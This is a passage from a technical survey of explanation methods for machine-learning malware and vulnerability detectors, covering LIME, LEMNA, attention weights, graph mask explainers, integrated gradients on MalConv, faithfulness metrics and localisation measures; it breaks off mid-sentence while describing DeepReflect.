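Guo and colleagues tested it on a detector of malicious PDF files and on a network that finds where functions begin in machine code. On the PDF detector, its approximation of the scores had less than a quarter of LIME's error. They set $S$ to 0.0001 for machine code but to 10,000 for PDFs, because they considered the PDF features fairly independent. At 10,000 the constraint has almost no effect, so the improvement on malware must come mostly from the mixture. The PDF detector's input was a list of 135 features, such as the number of JavaScript markers, so an explanation can identify a feature but not its place in the file.

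The byte-level results all come from the search for function starts, where LEMNA often highlighted the filler instructions that compilers tend to put before a function. Reverse engineers use the same clue. The fused lasso suits this task because the relevant bytes are adjacent. In a control-flow graph, one jump can connect two blocks at opposite ends of the file, and grouping neighbouring bytes doesn't help link them.

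LEMNA's final explanation also comes from one linear model, so it gives each feature a single weight. The mixture makes the weights more likely to describe the detector's behaviour near this file, but they can't show that two features mattered only in combination.

### Attention weights

Some detectors produce numbers that look like an explanation without any extra work. In a graph attention network, a node doesn't treat its neighbours equally when it collects their vectors. It computes a raw score $e_{ij}$ for each neighbour $j$ and turns these into weights that add up to 1:

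$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \exp(e_{ik})}$$

The Android detector in *Explainable Android Malware Detection and Malicious Code Localization Using Graph Attention* scores each node by averaging the attention weights on its edges. This average can be informative only if it uses the weights that the node receives from others. The weights that a node assigns to its own neighbours always add up to 1, so their average is 1 divided by the number of neighbours, whatever the network has learned.

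An attention weight measures how much of one node's vector passes to another, not how much that node affects the score. A node can get a large weight and push the score down, or pass on a vector that later layers don't use. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), by Jain and Wallace, compared attention weights in text classifiers with gradients and with the effect of leaving out one word at a time. According to the summary in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), the weights didn't correlate consistently with either measure, and many quite different sets of weights led to similar outputs.

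Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a milder conclusion after altering the weights in trained text classifiers. Higher weights tended to matter more, but in many cases ranking by gradients was a better guide, and they call attention "by no means a fail-safe indicator". Both experiments used language, so the problem could be larger or smaller in malware detectors. But its cause, that attention measures only one step of the computation, applies to any network that uses attention.

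### Masks over graphs

For graph neural networks there is a more direct approach: look for a small piece of the graph on which the detector gives the same verdict. A graph with $m$ edges has $2^m$ possible pieces, so trying them all is hopeless. GNNExplainer, by Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), gives each edge a dial between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the dials together by gradient descent, leaving the detector itself unchanged:

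$$\min_{M}\ -\log P\big(y \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\big) + \text{a penalty on the size of the mask}$$

$A$ is the table of the graph's edges, $X$ holds the node features and $y$ is the verdict to explain. The function $\sigma$ maps each entry of the mask $M$ to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the edge table and the mask entry by entry. The first term favours a mask that preserves the verdict, and the penalty favours a small one. The method then discards the edges with low mask values. It uses a second mask to do the same for node features.

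A mask distinguishes the two detectors that Shapley values could not. It has to keep both the logo and the form for detector A, but only one of them for detector B, where the size penalty favours dropping the other. Which one it drops may depend only on the random starting position of the dials, and the analyst will not learn that the dropped part would also have been enough. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes this weakness more generally. Only the prediction guides the search, so the same graph can get different explanations on different runs.

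Masks and gradients may also be more closely related than they look. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) proves that in a simple case, where each neighbour adds its own term to the output, GNNExplainer's ideal mask keeps exactly the edges whose gradient times input is positive. The mask search can do more in deeper networks, but Ying and colleagues don't guarantee that it finds the best mask.

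GNNExplainer starts from scratch for every graph, which is slow if there are thousands of alarms. PGExplainer, from Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, trains one small network to set the dials for all graphs. It takes the detector's final vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$ for the two ends of an edge and computes the probability of keeping that edge:

$$P(\text{keep edge } ij) = \sigma\big(\mathrm{MLP}([z_i; z_j])\big)$$

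MLP is the small network. During training, PGExplainer samples subgraphs using these probabilities, runs the detector on them and adjusts the small network until the detector's verdicts on the subgraphs match its verdicts on the full graphs. Explaining a new graph then takes only one pass. The shared network learns patterns that recur across many samples. This makes explanations more uniform, but the network might give too little weight to a trick that occurs in only one program.

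### CFGExplainer

Herath, Wakodikar and colleagues designed *CFGExplainer* for control-flow graphs. It scores nodes instead of edges because each node is a block of code, and blocks are what an analyst reads. The detector first computes a vector $z_i$ for every block and a class $c$ for the program. One small network, $\Theta_s$, then turns each vector into a score $\psi_i$ between 0 and 1, and a second one, $\Theta_c$, tries to predict the detector's class from the vectors multiplied by their scores:

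$$\psi_i = \Theta_s(z_i), \qquad \hat{y} = \Theta_c(\psi_1 z_1, \dots, \psi_n z_n), \qquad \text{loss} = -\log \hat{y}[c]$$

Here $\hat{y}[c]$ is the probability that the second network gives to class $c$. Because the two networks train together, blocks that help the prediction should end up with high scores without anyone labelling blocks by hand. To explain a program, CFGExplainer removes the lowest-scoring tenth of its blocks, recomputes the vectors on the remaining blocks, rescores them and repeats. The order of removal ranks every block in the program.

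Herath and colleagues used 1,056 graphs, divided equally among 11 malware families and a set of benign programs. The detector classified 98% of the complete graphs correctly. It still classified about 71% correctly when given only the top-ranked fifth of the blocks, far more than with the blocks chosen by general-purpose explainers. But in the largest program, which has 7,352 blocks, a fifth is about 1,470. The detector also had to name the malware family, so the highlighted blocks may show what distinguishes one family from another, such as Bagle from Zbot, rather than what makes either harmful.

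The design has two weaknesses. The scores reflect which blocks help the second network imitate the detector, and these may differ from the blocks the detector used. The loss also has no term that pushes scores down, so a useless block can keep a high score as long as it doesn't make the imitation worse.

It is easy to find something sinister in a block of code once a tool has highlighted it. Herath and colleagues read the highlighted code of 11 to 15 samples from each malware family and found several suspicious patterns. In a sample of Bifrose, for example, a call to the Windows function Sleep came just before an instruction that overwrote the register where functions leave their results. They took this as a sign that the malware was manipulating a return value. But Sleep doesn't return a value, and ordinary compiled code reuses that register all the time.

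More recent malware research mostly combines or adapts these explainers. *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) merges the edge rankings of its two best explainers, then builds the highlighted part of the graph so that its edges connect, since scattered edges are hard to read as code. *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection* (2026) covers detectors in which a gate selects which of six smaller networks handle each program, and it weights each network's contribution to the explanation by the gate's choice. Simpler tools may still be competitive. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Cyber Malware Analysis* (2022) found that gradient methods needed less computation and worked better than masks and other perturbations on malware control-flow graphs.

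### MalConv and the file header

*Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2019) contains the clearest case of an attribution that fails to point to malicious code. They applied integrated gradients to a version of MalConv that reads the first megabyte of a Windows program. Such a file starts with a DOS header, kept for compatibility with DOS, which preceded Windows. The COFF header comes next and holds general information about the file. It is followed by the "optional" header, which Windows uses to load the program. The sections come after the headers, and the one named .text normally contains the compiled code.

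The researchers considered two baselines: a file full of zeros, and an empty file in which every position holds a special symbol for "no byte". They chose the empty file because MalConv gave the file of zeros a 20% chance of being malware. MalConv represents each byte by eight numbers, so integrated gradients produced eight scores per byte. The researchers averaged these scores for each byte and added up the averages for each region of the file.

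The code section (.text) had a large effect on the score, but the COFF and optional headers, which total only a few hundred bytes, had a larger one. MalConv also gave weight to bytes throughout the DOS header, although modern Windows uses only two values in it. The paper's abstract describes the network as learning nothing meaningful from the code, which is hard to reconcile with the large effect of .text.

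If this attribution is correct, an analyst who opens the file at the highlighted bytes will find the program's type, its size and instructions for loading it. The malicious routine is elsewhere in the file. Integrated gradients have described MalConv accurately, because it did rely on the header. A more faithful method would only highlight the header more strongly, since MalConv never had to find the harmful code to get the label right.

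Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) returned to the question in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, using 210 malicious files and 210 benign ones. They examined MalConv and BBDNN, a deeper network that reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file, again using integrated gradients with an empty file as the baseline. For each region, they squared the attributions, added them up and divided by the total for the file. In the table below, slack is the unused space that a compiler leaves between sections, and the last column is what remains after subtracting the other three.

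| Detector and files | Code | Slack | DOS header | Rest of the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, malicious | 51.1% | 9.1% | 7.1% | 32.7% |
| MalConv, benign | 53.9% | 25.7% | 4.9% | 15.5% |
| BBDNN, malicious | 55.3% | 11.2% | 2.7% | 30.8% |
| BBDNN, benign | 48.0% | 40.8% | 2.3% | 8.9% |

Code ranks first in every row, but this doesn't contradict the 2019 finding. Perasso and colleagues didn't score the COFF and optional headers separately, so any weight these had is included in the last column. Larger regions also collect more attribution simply because they contain more bytes. If code makes up half of what the detector reads, then half of the attribution doesn't show that the detector gives code disproportionate weight.

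Slack space has no function, yet it accounts for a quarter of MalConv's attribution on benign files and two fifths of BBDNN's. The baseline could explain part of this. Slack usually consists of zeros, and MalConv's output on the file full of zeros shows that it doesn't treat a zero as equivalent to no byte. The benign files also all came from a fresh installation of Windows 11, so they may share patterns from Microsoft's compilers that other benign software lacks.

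### Shortcuts

Headers and slack may both be shortcuts, which attribution is good at revealing. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right 94% of the time on new posts from the same collection. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message header, a flaw that could not be seen from the accuracy figure. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

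Somebody still has to recognise the shortcut. Anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, but it takes knowledge of the Windows file format to see that most of the DOS header is irrelevant. Even an expert might hesitate over the COFF header, because an odd header can be a fair clue of an unusual build tool. Such a clue may be reliable in practice, but it doesn't show where the harmful code is.

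Some researchers try to detect shortcuts from the way a model learns. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in classifiers of encrypted network traffic, describes earlier methods that assume shortcuts are easier to learn than relevant features. One groups the training examples by the model's behaviour early in training. This needs less expertise, but a real sign of malware can also be easy to learn, so an expert would still have to check the results.

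Retraining can reduce a detector's reliance on a misleading feature once someone has identified it. For each PDF that their detector misclassified, Guo and colleagues made copies with random values for the five most misleading features and added them to the training data. On 3,000 test files, missed malicious files fell from 28 to 10 and false alarms from 13 to 5. They seem to have taken the misclassified PDFs from the same test files, in which case the gain on new files would probably be smaller.

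### Retrained detectors that disagree

Retraining a model can unintentionally change which parts of the input an explanation highlights. In *Toward Trustworthy Deep Learning in Security*, Go and Lee (2018) retrained models for security tasks with the same data, settings and initialisation method. The new models gave the same answers, but on many samples they focused on significantly different parts of the input. Some of this difference may come from the visual explanation method Go and Lee used rather than from the models. Herath and colleagues also warn that different graph neural networks may rely on different blocks to reach the same verdict.

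Two detectors that agree on every file in a test set can still get different attributions. One of the conditions behind integrated gradients requires two networks to get identical attributions, but only if they give the same output for every possible input, and the detectors may disagree on inputs that nobody tested. Attributions are computed from such untested inputs, including the partly deleted pages that LIME submits and the points between an empty file and a real one that integrated gradients uses.

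If a security company retrains its detector every week, the attribution for the same file could highlight the import table one week and a block of code the next, even if the verdict stays the same. Each highlight might correctly describe the detector that produced it.

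## Faithfulness: testing whether an explanation describes the detector

If the highlighted part of a file changes after retraining, either the detector now relies on something else or at least one of the explanations is wrong. Finding out which requires testing the explanations against the detector. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines a faithful explanation as one that marks the features the model relies on for its decision.

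A faithful explanation does not have to be plausible (look right to an expert) or correct as localisation. For the detector that had learned one phishing kit's layout, highlighting the fake bank page's login form would be plausible and correct as localisation, but unfaithful. Highlighting the footer and help text would be faithful, although most analysts would reject it.

Researchers have sometimes tested plausibility under another name. Chen, Yagemann and Downing (2019), in *To believe or not to believe*, used "fidelity" to mean agreement with security expertise. They recorded Adobe's PDF reader opening 1,249 benign files and 1,314 malicious ones from a single family, and turned each recording into an image for a classifier. They traced the few spots that LIME highlighted in one malicious image to a call that the PDF reader had made several hundred times in a row, in TIFF-handling code with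 a well-known vulnerability. The same pattern occurred in every malicious recording and in no benign one. This is good evidence that LIME pointed to the exploit. But the classifier was right on every test file, so the two groups may have differed in many ways that it could have used, and the researchers don't report removing the repeated calls to see whether the score changed.

An expert's approval doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either. For *Evaluation of explanation methods in security applications* (Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, 2024), a specialist with ten years' experience of malware defence reviewed six explanations of a PDF malware detector. The specialist would accept only a method whose top three features were the average, maximum and minimum position of images in the file, in that order. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a related white-box method, produced that ranking,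 while LIME put the number of JavaScript markers first. Integrated gradients also had the best faithfulness score of the four methods rated, 0.777 against 0.217 for LIME, so in this case the specialist's preference matched the measurement. The specialist still asked whether the inconsistency came from the model or from the explanation method, which nobody can tell from how plausible a ranking looks.

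### The measures

The most common measure is the deletion test, which removes the highest-scored features and records what happens to the detector's score. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, write it as

$$\mathrm{DA}_k(x) = f_c\big(x \mid x_1 = 0, \dots, x_k = 0\big)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the $k$ features with the highest attributions and $f_c$ is the score for the class the detector originally chose. Repeating this for larger and larger $k$ gives a curve. A small area under the curve means that the score collapsed after a few deletions, as it should if the explanation put the right features first.

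An explanation that marks half the file will probably include the right features, but nobody can read it. To measure sparsity, Warnecke and colleagues scale the attributions to lie between −1 and 1, draw their histogram $h$ and compute the share that lies within a distance $r$ of zero:

$$\mathrm{MAZ}(r) = \int_{-r}^{r} h(a)\, da$$

If an explanation marks only a few instructions out of thousands, nearly all its attributions are close to zero and the area under this curve is close to 1.

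For graphs, an explanation is usually a subgraph $S$ of the full graph $G$, and researchers test it in two directions. Shokouhinejad and colleagues average both over $N$ samples:

$$\mathrm{Fid}^{+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(G_i) - f(G_i - S_i)\big), \qquad \mathrm{Fid}^{-} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(G_i) - f(S_i)\big)$$

A high $\mathrm{Fid}^{+}$ means that the score falls without the subgraph, and a $\mathrm{Fid}^{-}$ near zero means that the subgraph alone is enough to produce the same score. Consider again the two detectors that respond only to the logo and the form, where detector A needs both and detector B needs only one:

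| Highlighted part | Detector A: Fid⁺ | Detector A: Fid⁻ | Detector B: Fid⁺ | Detector B: Fid⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logo and form | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| logo only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| footer | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

With detector B, the logo and the footer both have a $\mathrm{Fid}^{+}$ of zero, although the detector responds to the logo and ignores the footer. Only $\mathrm{Fid}^{-}$ distinguishes them, so a paper that reports $\mathrm{Fid}^{+}$ alone can make a good explanation look worthless. Marking the entire page would make $\mathrm{Fid}^{-}$ zero, so a paper also has to report the size of the subgraph.

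The last measure is the overlap between the top $k$ features, $T_i$ and $T_j$, of two explanations of the same sample:

$$\mathrm{IS}(i,j) = \frac{|T_i \cap T_j|}{k}$$

Overlap can be measured between the explanations from two methods or from two runs of one method. Low overlap between runs suggests that the explanations are unreliable, but high overlap is little evidence that they describe the detector. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020) note in *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* that a filter that traces the edges in a photograph gives the same result every time without using the classifier.

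### Six explainers on four security models

Warnecke and colleagues applied these ideas to three black-box explainers (LIME, LEMNA and SHAP) and three white-box ones (plain gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP). SHAP is Lundberg and Lee's method for estimating Shapley values. LRP passes the detector's score back through the network one layer at a time, dividing it among the units of each layer so that the total stays the same.

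The researchers rebuilt four published systems to explain. Drebin+ detects Android malware from a list of each app's permissions, calls and network addresses, and they trained it on three quarters of a collection of 129,013 apps. DAMD also detects Android malware, but reads the raw sequence of instructions, and its collection had only 2,123 apps. Mimicus+ detects malicious PDF files from 135 features, and VulDeePecker looks for security flaws in short snippets of C and C++ code. The averages over all four were:

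| Explainer | Area under deletion curve (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is sparser) | Overlap between runs | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.2 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

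The white-box methods did better, though their perfect overlap between runs is expected because they perform the same fixed computation each time. LEMNA did worse than LIME even on PDF files, where Guo and colleagues had reported that LEMNA approximated the detector's scores with less than a quarter of LIME's error. A closer fit to the scores apparently doesn't guarantee a better ranking of features, although Warnecke and colleagues used their own reimplementation of LEMNA.

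The differences were largest on DAMD, where only integrated gradients and LRP had much effect on the score. Between runs on DAMD, LIME's lists of the top 50 features had about two features in common on average, and those of LEMNA and SHAP had fewer than one. LIME and LEMNA each worked from 500 variants of an app, while the largest apps had more than 500,000 instructions. With so few variants, many sets of weights fit the scores equally well, and which one the analyst sees depends on chance. More variants would probably help, but LEMNA already took about an hour for the largest app.

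Sparsity matters most to the person who reads the explanation. For one malicious app in the DAMD collection, 14 features had a scaled attribution above 0.2 under LRP, compared with 2,048 under LEMNA, whose constraint favours long runs of code. In the GoldDream family, the instructions LRP highlighted belonged to a method that intercepts text messages and phone calls and stores the details before the app sends them to a server. Within each of the three families the researchers examined, LRP and integrated gradients highlighted an identical sequence in every member. These highlights did well on the deletion test, made sense to an expert and marked harmful code, three properties that don't necessarily occur together.

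The black-box methods had much more difficulty explaining benign verdicts than malicious ones. These methods fit weights to how the verdict changes across variants of the app, so if nearly every variant gets the same verdict as the original, all the weights come out near zero. Warnecke and colleagues found that having about 5% of the variants in the opposite class can be enough. About 97% of the malicious apps in Drebin+ and 95% in DAMD reached that level, compared with only about a quarter to a third of the benign apps in Drebin+ and 3% to 6% in DAMD (the paper gives slightly different figures in different places).

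This happens because a few features make an app look malicious, so deleting some of them at random often changes the verdict to benign, whereas deleting features from a benign app rarely makes it look malicious. The empty explanation is arguably correct, since the app passed because the detector found no signs of malware, which leaves no features to point to. But an analyst who wants to know why the detector missed a malicious app will also get an empty explanation, because that app too received a benign verdict.

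The more faithful explanations also exposed problems in all four systems. Mimicus+ relied heavily on counts of JavaScript elements, which occurred in about 88% of the malicious PDF files and 6% of the benign ones. JavaScript is a real clue, but malware without it might evade the detector. Mimicus+ also used the number of pages in US letter format, which has no obvious connection with harm. Drebin+ treated a touchscreen, a launcher entry and permission to use the internet as signs of a benign app, although malicious apps often have them too. VulDeePecker gave weight to semicolons and brackets, and it cut each snippet to 50 tokens, which sometimes removed the information needed to recognise the flaw. Warnecke (2024) concludes in *Security Viewpoints on Explainable Machine Learning* that many existing models don't necessarily address the problem they were trained for.

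A customer with only black-box access can't run LRP on the detector, but could run it on a substitute network trained to imitate the detector. Warnecke and colleagues found that explanations of such substitutes shared about 70% of their top ten features with explanations of the original detector for Drebin+, and about 55% for Mimicus+, which classifies PDF files. These overlaps were higher than those for black-box explainers. However, the explanations are faithful to the substitute, and can differ from those of the detector that raised the alarm.

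### Sanity checks on Android malware

Fan and colleagues asked whether explainers that need only black-box access could be trusted for Android malware. They tested LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, as well as Anchor and LORE, which explain a verdict with a short if-then rule. Their five malware collections ranged from 1,260 to 9,133 apps, and they used 10,000 apps from Google Play as the benign class. They represented each app by 295 yes-or-no features, mostly calls to Android functions, and their main detector was a random forest.

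The five explainers agreed very little, with an average similarity below 0.3 in every collection. For one app, LIME counted permission to read text messages as evidence of malware, while SHAP counted it as evidence against. At least one of these explanations must mislead an analyst. The researchers used three checks to assess which methods were more trustworthy.

To check stability, they trained nearly identical forests of 98, 99, 100 and 101 trees and compared the explanations of the same app. LIME and SHAP scored around 0.85, where 1 means identical features, while Anchor, LORE and LEMNA stayed below 0.6. To check robustness, they trained the forests to name the malware family, then measured how similar the explanations were within a family and subtracted the similarity across families. With the top five features in one collection of 36 families, LIME scored 0.840 − 0.229 = 0.611, SHAP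 0.354 and LEMNA 0.144. The third check, effectiveness, is a deletion test that measures only whether the verdict changes when the top features are switched to their opposite values. LIME did best again. In the smallest malware collection, switching LIME's top five features changed 71% of the verdicts.

SHAP was among the most stable methods in Fan and colleagues' comparison and the least stable in Warnecke and colleagues'. One would expect the opposite, because only Fan and colleagues changed the model. Input size is a likely reason, since a few hundred variants cover 295 features much better than they cover the thousands in Drebin+ or the hundreds of thousands in DAMD. A method's stability on a short list of features is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave on raw code.

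Two of the checks also make assumptions about the detector that may be false. The stability check assumes that forests which reach the same verdict use the same features. They can use different ones, especially when several features carry the same information, and an explainer that reports the difference scores lower. Fan and colleagues found that the ten most informative features were almost the same in all four forests, but that describes each forest as a whole and not its decision on one app. The robustness check assumes that apps which do the same harm get their verdict for the same reason. If a detector recognised one half of a family by its text messages and the other half by an advertising library, a faithful explainer would score badly.

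### Inputs that no real program or page resembles

A more basic weakness of deletion tests is that removing random words can lower a detector's score more than removing the words an explanation ranks highest. This problem, which He and colleagues call random dominance, appeared in their test on a snippet of vulnerable code. Removing the 20% of words that plain gradients ranked highest lowered the detector's score by 72.33%. Integrated gradients ranked quite different words highest, and removing those lowered the score by about as much. Removing 20% of the words at random lowered it by 88.13%, so random selection would count as the best explanation of the three under a deletion test.

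This probably happens because a partly deleted input is unlike anything the model saw in training. When He and colleagues deleted the top features from a collection of small photographs, the share flagged by a detector of unusual inputs rose from 10.15% to 64.24%. When they instead pasted the top features onto a black background, it flagged 99.99%. A model's score on such an input may reflect how unusual the input is more than the missing feature.

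Deleting features can also make programs and web pages unrealistic. If an app's feature list loses the permission to send text messages but keeps the call that sends them, it describes an app that wouldn't work. A login page without its password field is equally odd. In the security tasks, random dominance was milder than with photographs, but it still appeared on DAMD and VulDeePecker, where the inputs are more complex. He and colleagues noticed that malicious samples were more likely than benign ones to change class under random deletion. A falling score is therefore weak evidence for a particular highlight unless random deletions of the same size lower the score much less. The averages from the six-explainer comparison rank the methods against one another but don't include this baseline.

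He and colleagues propose three tests that avoid damaged inputs by following a trend. In two of them, the researchers add an artificial marker to some of the training data and train the model to respond to it, so that they know at least one thing the model relies on. One test saves copies of the model while it is learning the marker. As the model's response to the marker grows, a faithful explainer should highlight more of it. Another keeps the trained model fixed and shows it inputs with between 10% and 100% of the marker. The third test uses no marker. It follows ordinary training and checks whether the highlighted features settle down at the same pace as the model's error. In each case the result is a correlation between two series:

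$$\rho(P, S) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(P, S)}{\sigma_P\, \sigma_S}$$

In the first two tests, $P$ is the model's response to the marker at each step and $S$ is that marker's share. A value of 1 means $P$ and $S$ rise and fall together. In an example with photographs, plain gradients reached 0.979 and LIME reached 0.607 as the model learned the marker.

The results on security models partly contradict the earlier ranking. For malicious PDF files, plain gradients averaged 0.66 over the three tests, and a variant of integrated gradients that averages over noisy copies of the input scored 0.63. Ordinary integrated gradients did poorly, although it had the lowest deletion area of all six methods on Warnecke and colleagues' PDF detector. It was the best method on the vulnerability detector, but its average was only 0.45, a small correlation on the scale He and colleagues use. On Android code, the white-box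 methods except DeepLIFT again did better than the black-box ones.

These tests fix the problem of strange inputs but have other drawbacks. The marker tests examine a related model that has also learned the marker, rather than the detector a company has deployed. They also measure how well an explainer finds one compact, easily learned pattern, whereas a real verdict may depend on hundreds of weak clues. The test without a marker is more general but less direct, because an explanation can stabilise during training and still be wrong. All of these tests also take more computing, because each trend requires five to ten saved models or altered inputs.

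Testing explanations on a model with a known shortcut is a more direct check. He et al. trained a classifier on pictures in which aeroplanes always appeared at the coast and cats always in a bedroom. The classifier was right 90.10% of the time on the backgrounds alone and 58.45% on the objects alone, so a faithful explanation should mostly mark the background. The noise-averaging variant of integrated gradients did so, with a similarity of 0.81 to the true background. Ordinary integrated gradients also marked the aeroplane and scored 0.25. An analyst would probably have preferred this less faithful explanation because it includes the aeroplane.

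Other repairs each remove one objection but leave another. One is to retrain the model after deleting the top features, so that inputs with gaps resemble its training data. He et al. object that the new model may stay accurate by using weaker clues in what remains, even if the original relied on the deleted features. Another is to replace the model's learned weights with random numbers and check whether the explanation changes. Adebayo et al. did this with image classifiers and, according to Fan et al., found that some widely used explanation methods did not depend on the model's weights or its training data. This is a good way to reject a method, but an explanation that does change may still be inaccurate.

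In *Hunting for Truth*, Ganz, Rall and colleagues (2023) create their own local ground truth for detectors of software vulnerabilities. They examine the code that an explanation marks as relevant using directed fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs chosen to reach a particular place. This can reveal whether the marked code is related to the flaw, so it tests localisation rather than faithfulness. If a detector found the flaw by counting semicolons, an explanation that marked the semicolons would be faithful but would fail this test.

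### Explanations of malware graphs

Cutting a subgraph out of a program also produces an unusual input, and the cutting method can matter as much as the explanation. Shokouhinejad and colleagues trained a graph neural network on the control-flow graphs of 2,146 malicious and 510 benign programs, and it reached 94.74% accuracy. They then compared five explainers by keeping only the edges each one ranked highest and running the network on what was left.

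Keeping only the highest-ranked edges usually leaves disconnected pieces, but the network was trained mostly on connected graphs. The researchers therefore tried a second procedure, which starts from the highest-ranked edge and repeatedly adds the best edge that touches those already chosen. For GNNExplainer, this nearly doubled the accuracy whenever the subgraph had less than 90% of the original edges. Both procedures used the same edge scores, so a large part of what looked like a poor explanation came from how the subgraph was selected.

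The explainers ranked in the same order under each procedure. Integrated gradients and the two other gradient methods did best, followed by PGExplainer and then GNNExplainer. This matches the earlier finding that gradient methods outperform mask-based methods on malware graphs. The survey *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025) includes a gradient method and a version of LRP for graphs among its recommended explainers.

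Even high accuracy on small subgraphs is hard to interpret here, because about 81% of the programs were malicious. If the test files had the same mix, a network that labelled every subgraph malicious would be right about four times in five. Also, if malicious programs in a collection tend to have smaller graphs than benign ones, a network could learn to label small graphs malicious. Almost any piece cut from a malicious program would then get the right label and a $\mathrm{Fid}^{-}$ near zero because it is small, whatever code it contains. Testing random connected subgraphs of the same size would reveal this, since they would do just as well.

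Shokouhinejad and colleagues also tested whether the measures are stable. They made 20 copies of each graph with roughly 1% of the nodes or edges missing, kept the copies for which the verdict and the network's internal summary of the graph had hardly changed, and recorded the gap between the highest and lowest fidelity. The gaps were mostly narrow for $\mathrm{Fid}^{+}$ and somewhat wider for $\mathrm{Fid}^{-}$. But quite different subgraphs can have the same fidelity, as the logo and the form do for detector B, so a narrow gap doesn't mean an analyst would see the same code highlighted each time.

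Fidelity can also depend on the explanation's level of detail. *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks* (2026) explains programs at the level of the control-flow graph and at the finer level of assembly instructions. $\mathrm{Fid}^{+}$ was 0.675 at the coarser level, which supports the paper's claim that the highlighted blocks were necessary for the verdict. It was 0.030 at the finer level. The highlighted instructions may have been the wrong ones, or the remaining instructions may have been enough for the verdict without them. The finer explanation narrows an analyst's search, but there is much less reason to believe that the verdict depended on the instructions it highlights.

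That study computes its measures only on samples the detector classified correctly, because it aims to explain what characterises each class. This is reasonable for research, but it leaves out false alarms, where an analyst most needs to know what went wrong. An explainer that scores well on correct verdicts could still do badly on mistaken ones, which often involve unusual files.

Some graph networks need no separate explainer because they first select a subgraph and then classify the program from it. These self-explaining networks have a $\mathrm{Fid}^{-}$ close to zero by design, so a low value is little evidence that their explanations are faithful. If the selected nodes have already exchanged information with their neighbours, code outside the selection can still affect the verdict. The choice of subgraph can also encode the verdict. If a network always picks the footer on phishing pages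 and the logo on genuine ones, its final step only has to check which one it received, and the network may have based that choice on other parts of the page. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* lists two self-explaining designs, GIB and KER-GNN, and recommends neither for malware.

### The dispute over attention

Attention weights seem to have an advantage over any separate explainer because the detector itself multiplies its vectors by them. Jain and Wallace objected that the weights can't be the reason for a verdict if the detector would have reached the same verdict with its attention on other words.

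One reply is that a verdict may have several sufficient reasons. Detector B would have raised its alarm with the form alone, but the logo may still have contributed when both were present. Replacing a trained network's attention weights by hand also puts it in a state that training might never have produced, and deletion tests face the same kind of objection. These points defend attention as one possible account of a decision, but they don't establish that the part with the highest weight mattered most. An analyst assumes this when a tool colours the code by attention, and Serrano and Smith's results count against it.

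Attention weights in a malware detector need to be tested like any other attribution, by comparing how much the score changes after deleting the highest-weighted blocks with how much it changes after deleting the same number of blocks at random. This comparison is imperfect in a graph network, because after message passing a block's high weight may reflect code elsewhere in the graph, which remains when the block is deleted.

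## Localisation in malware code, measured against known malicious code

A deletion test can show that a detector relied on a block of code, but not whether that code does any harm. To find that out, researchers compare the highlighted parts with ground truth. With $M$ for the set of marked parts, $T$ for the set of malicious ones and $N$ for the number of parts in the program, the usual measures are

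$$\text{precision} = \frac{|M \cap T|}{|M|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|M \cap T|}{|T|}, \qquad \text{reading saved} = 1 - \frac{|M|}{N}$$

Precision is the share of marked parts that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious parts that the tool marked. Reading saved is the share of the program that an analyst can skip by reading only the marked parts.

Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, 10 of them malicious, and a tool marks 50 functions, including 8 of the malicious ones. Its recall is 80%, its precision is 16%, and an analyst who reads only the marked functions skips 95% of the total. Fifty functions picked at random would contain half a malicious function on average, so the tool's precision is 16 times what chance would give. The two missed functions are a bigger problem than the 42 wrongly marked ones, because an analyst can discard a wrongly marked function after reading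 it, but nothing in the output points to a function that the tool missed.

Accuracy, the share of all functions that the tool classified correctly, is almost useless here. The tool in the example gets 956 of the 1,000 functions right, while a tool that marks nothing gets 990 right. Many papers also give the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 27% for the example tool. F1 is more informative than accuracy, but it doesn't show whether precision or recall is low.

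### Marking unfamiliar code

DeepReflect, the tool that Downing and colleagues presented in 2021, needs no labels on individual functions and doesn't even need malware for training. It describes each basic block by 18 numbers: two for its position in the control-flow graph, six counts of instruction types, and ten counts of system calls by category, such as files, registry or network. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then restore it, trains on the blocks of benign programs only. When it receives malware, it restores familiar blocks well and unfamiliar ones badly. The error for block $i$ is

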